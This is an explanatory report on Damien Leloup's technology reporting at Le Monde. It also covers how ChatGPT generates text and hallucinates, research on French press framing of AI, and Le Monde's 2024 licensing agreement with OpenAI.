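# Damien Leloup's reporting in Le Monde on ChatGPT and generative AI

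## Who is Damien Leloup, and in what setting did the coverage appear?

Damien Leloup is a French investigative journalist at the Paris daily Le Monde who writes mainly about technology. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request, became central to the technology industry after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Le Monde's reporters cover OpenAI, and its publisher has licensed the paper's articles to the company since March 2024.

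The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Tips and Tools for Uncovering Online Scams*, a training session for reporters, introduces Leloup as an investigative reporter with a strong focus on tech who often works on collaborative projects, and names two of them, the Uber Files and the Pegasus project. The Uber Files drew on leaked internal documents from the ride-hailing company. The Pegasus project began with a leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers that clients of the Israeli company NSO Group had selected for surveillance. According to Forbidden Stories' *About the Pegasus Project* (2021), the numbers came from more than 50 countries and went back to 2016. NSO said it sells its spyware, Pegasus, to governments for use against people they suspect of serious crime and terrorism.

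Leloup has continued to write about surveillance since. Internazionale's *Damien Leloup*, the author index of an Italian magazine that translates the foreign press, lists the Pegasus story of July 2021, written with a colleague, Martin Untersinger, and another joint article from July 2026 on how the Moroccan security services use wiretaps, hidden cameras and spyware against journalists and opponents. It also lists a December 2023 article on Cyprus, where thousands of technology companies have settled, many of them Russian firms getting round international sanctions.

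The other half of the beat is fraud on online platforms. Leloup has reported on investment scams, dropshipping (selling goods the seller never stocks) and what GIJN's organisers call the "gray economy" of affiliate marketing, in which people earn a commission for steering buyers to a product. In a filmed masterclass for GIJN, Leloup explains how to recognise a scam and how to search ad libraries, which are platforms' public databases of the advertisements they carry. Leloup also urges reporters to contact victims, because a story cannot convey the full impact of a scam without them.

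Neither the GIJN profile nor the three articles in the Italian index mention AI. This is weak evidence about what else Leloup has written, since a profile for a session on scams will naturally emphasize scams. The profile and articles do show that his documented work is about companies, money and the people technology harms, and that he came to the ChatGPT period from that background rather than from computer science.

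### How ChatGPT produces text

In *ChatGPT*, a talk to a French network for social science methods, Chatelain (2023) defined ChatGPT as a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation. People type requests, or prompts, in ordinary language. Its replies come from a large language model, a neural network that OpenAI trains on a very large amount of text. In 2023 ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both, but their successors produce text in the same basic way.

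A language model has one elementary operation. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. During training the software compares these probabilities with the token that really did come next in the training text, then adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the real token would have scored a little higher. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To write, the program selects one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. The probability of a complete passage is therefore a product of many small steps:

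P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens in order, and the upright bar means "given what precedes".

That formula does not account for truth, which is the root cause of hallucination, where a language model presents a false or invented statement as fact. An article in L'Humanité (2023), from a series the newspaper ran with the French Academy of Sciences, explained that ChatGPT's designers built it to give one of the most probable answers, which need not be correct.

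Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model assigns 70% to Canberra, 25% to Sydney and the rest to other words. If the program draws at random according to those odds, about one answer in four will be Sydney. The model then computes the next tokens from text that includes Sydney, so the following sentence may well give a reason why Sydney became the capital. Always choosing the most likely token would fix this case, but it would not help with an obscure court ruling or a little-known person's date of birth. The training text contains almost nothing about these, so the most likely continuation is just a plausible case name or year. The wording is as fluent as it would be for a well-known fact, so readers can't tell from the style that the answer may be wrong.

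Developers can reduce the problem by having the program search for documents first and add them to the text that the model continues. This gives the model a better source than its training, although it can still misreport the documents' contents. It also makes reliable news archives commercially valuable to AI companies, which matters for the contract that Le Monde signed in 2024.

### AI in the French press before ChatGPT

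French newspapers had covered AI for years before ChatGPT came out. Tsimpoukis's *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground* is the fullest measurement of that earlier coverage. It uses 13,795 articles from nine national newspapers, published between 1 January 2012 and 30 June 2022. Le Monde supplied 2,113 of them, about 15%. Tsimpoukis also collected 3.6 million posts from X from the same period, and 63,213 Facebook posts that run to 24 November 2022.

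Tsimpoukis aimed to identify framing, meaning the choice of what a report stresses, whom it quotes and what it treats as the problem. Because nobody can read millions of posts, Tsimpoukis used software that splits the texts into segments and sorts them into classes by which words tend to occur together. Segments that share words such as "start-up", "investment" and "strategy" would fall into one class, and segments about cameras and civil liberties into another. Tsimpoukis treated each class as a frame and checked in which years it was unusually common. A program also extracted the names of people and organisations from the press texts and mapped which appeared together. For X, Tsimpoukis mapped who retweeted whom.

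In 2015 an open letter on autonomous weapons, whose signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, brought the risks of AI into the news. In 2018 President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy, the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani published a report on the subject within days, and the number of press articles rose to its highest level since the current wave of attention had begun. From 2016 to 2019, frames about the international economy and the large American and Chinese technology companies made up 18% of the press corpus, and those about government announcements, conferences and public money for start-ups made up another 22.55%. The recurring names fell into four large groups: the big technology companies, French and European politicians, car manufacturers, and the defence and aerospace industry. A small separate cluster contained the left-wing daily L'Humanité,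 the trade union CGT, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee.

Tsimpoukis concludes that AI entered the French news from the top down, through company and government announcements, and notes that researchers have found a similar dependence on industry in the British and Dutch press. The conclusion is plausible, but the method probably makes it look stronger than it is. Half of the articles come from two business dailies, Les Échos and La Tribune, where companies would dominate coverage of any subject. Counting names also doesn't distinguish an article that repeats a Google press release from one that attacks Google. The omissions in the coverage are more revealing. Tsimpoukis found no frame for the environmental cost of AI or for the little-seen labour of the people who label and filter data. In March 2024, the broadcaster France 24 carried an interview with a Kenyan moderator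 who had reviewed about 250 disturbing items a day so that OpenAI could keep such material out of its training data. A single broadcast doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that at least one French newsroom covered this labour after ChatGPT became famous.

Dissent was growing before then, mostly over facial recognition. Tsimpoukis quotes a 2018 article in Le Monde by Grégoire Allix on "smart cities", which described local authorities buying surveillance platforms with public subsidies and in a legal grey area. A year later, Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival, and critical articles about concrete uses of AI became more common across the press. Unlike the warnings of 2015, these articles dealt with a system already running in a place the reporter could visit.

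From 2020 the newspapers divided along political lines. Tsimpoukis compared how often they used different words and found two groups. Le Monde, Libération, La Croix and L'Humanité commonly used terms such as facial recognition, freedoms and regulation, while Les Échos, Le Figaro and La Tribune used a vocabulary of economics, innovation and national policy. Newspapers in the same group may still hold different opinions, since an article can discuss regulation in order to oppose it, but the grouping shows which questions about AI Le Monde tended to raise when the chatbots arrived.

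Opposition on social media was different. In the X data for 2020 to 2022, a cluster of far-right accounts and accounts that spread misinformation made up 4.36% of users, against 1.71% for critics of technology and the left. The first group linked AI to vaccines and to supposed plans to control the population. Among the critics, the most notable topic was Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after a paper on bias in large language models. So a very small French public was already arguing about the technology behind ChatGPT two years before the product existed. On Facebook in the same period, conspiracy theories made up 9.38% of the discussion, and cryptocurrencies and automated trading made up 18.11%. Much of the discussion of cryptocurrencies and trading consisted of promises of easy income, which is close to what Leloup covers as a reporter on scams.

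The press articles Tsimpoukis studied end five months before the release of ChatGPT, and the Facebook posts end six days before it. The study compares whole newspapers, so it provides a baseline for Le Monde but does not assess Leloup.

### Le Monde's agreement with OpenAI

On 13 March 2024 OpenAI announced partnerships with Le Monde and with Prisa Media, the Spanish group that publishes El País. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI partners with Le Monde and Prisa Media* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP, states that OpenAI may train its models on the publishers' articles and that ChatGPT can give users news summaries with links to the originals. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, presented the deal as a way to reach more readers while protecting the paper's integrity and revenue. The parties did not disclose the price.

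DDG's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a law firm's approving explanation of the contract, gives more of the terms. The agreement runs for several years and was the first between a French news publisher and a major AI company. When ChatGPT relies on Le Monde, it must display the paper's logo, the article's title and a link. The deal excludes photographs and news agency material. Le Monde receives what DDG calls a significant additional income, and the two companies' teams may jointly develop products using OpenAI's technology. Part of the money counts as payment for neighbouring rights, which are similar to copyright and let press publishers charge platforms for reusing their work. French law requires the publisher to share an "appropriate and equitable" portion of that payment with the editorial staff.

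The contract reversed the paper's position of the year before, when Le Monde, like several other French publishers, had barred AI companies from training their models on its sites without its consent, which made access something it could sell. The New York Times had instead sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. France 24 presented the two newspapers' responses as opposites, grouping the Associated Press and the German group Axel Springer with Le Monde, and the American site The Intercept with The New York Times. France 24's technology editor, Peter O'Brien, asked why OpenAI would pay for articles at all if, as AI companies maintain, anything publicly available is free to use. He also pointed out that freelance journalists and illustrators, who lack comparable bargaining power, felt left out of such deals.

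Le Monde's management had already set limits on the newsroom's use of AI in an appendix to the group's ethics charter. As DDG summarise it, journalists may not use generative AI to create editorial content from scratch, and the software may not replace the editorial teams, but it may assist them under strictly defined conditions. For the English edition, for example, DeepL makes a first translation, professional translators revise it, and English-speaking journalists edit and publish it. Le Monde also worked with Microsoft on audio versions of its articles.

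A newspaper that takes money from OpenAI and also reports on OpenAI has a conflict of interest, whatever its journalists do. Le Monde anticipated this objection, and according to DDG, its signatories stated that the agreement would in no way hinder the paper's journalists from investigating the AI sector, and OpenAI in particular. That addresses the most obvious worry, that a manager might stop a story, but editors could still go easier on a partner without being asked to, and readers have little to judge this by while the sum is secret. Some of the income also goes to the staff under the rule on neighbouring rights, which complicates matters slightly.

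The contract's existence is not evidence that it influenced Leloup or any other reporter. Le Monde had more than fifteen months to cover ChatGPT before signing in March 2024, so a reader can check for influence by comparing a journalist's articles from before and after that date. However, OpenAI's products and conduct were changing over the same years, which would have altered the coverage anyway.

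## What did Leloup tell readers about generative AI?

The evidence for this report includes no signed article or interview in which Leloup discusses ChatGPT, other chatbots or image generators, either in full or cited in someone else's work. He may still have written on the subject, because the evidence does not include Le Monde's own archive, where any such articles would most likely be. For now, there are no claims of his about capabilities, errors, hype, competition, public use or risk to report or to compare with the technology of 2026.

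One early article could be mistaken for Leloup's because its first author is also called Damien. On 16 January 2023, just under seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, the daily Aujourd'hui en France gave its front page and the next two pages to a report by Licata Caruso and Berrod (2023), *Ce qui se cache derrière ChatGPT*. They described a program that holds a natural conversation and composes poems, and that worried people as much as it fascinated them. They also wrongly explained the name as "chat with pre-trained langage model". GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a transformer being the type of neural network that the program uses. Several journalists at Le Monde also write about AI, so an article there on ChatGPT is evidence of Leloup's views only if it carries Leloup's name.

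If a signed article does turn up, its date will matter, especially for anything it reports about errors. Las Vergnas (2023) studied the references that ChatGPT 3.5 invented and found some improvement between May and July of that year, but only for English references on topics the model had been heavily trained on. Results in French remained unsatisfactory. A French journalist testing the chatbot that summer could therefore have reported, quite accurately, a worse tool than the one English-speaking colleagues were using. (Las Vergnas had ChatGPT generate much of the article's text, in what the abstract calls a joint effort with the human author.)

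Metheniti (2025) sorts hallucinations into unfaithful output, factual contradictions and factual fabrications. A chatbot's summary of a contract is unfaithful if it adds a clause the contract doesn't contain. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia contradicts a known fact, and citing a book that nobody wrote is a fabrication. A newer model might invent fewer books but still misreport a contract, so a journalist's general remark that ChatGPT "makes mistakes" would be hard to test against later versions without the example it was based on.

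Image generators have also changed quickly. In March 2025 ChatGPT drew a map of France full of imaginary towns. Imperatrice (2026) returned to the exercise seventeen months later in *De « Bordouse » à Bordeaux*, and the new map was far better, though it still contained geographical errors. This is a single informal comparison, but it shows that a description of the tool from early 2025 could be fair when published and badly out of date by August 2026.
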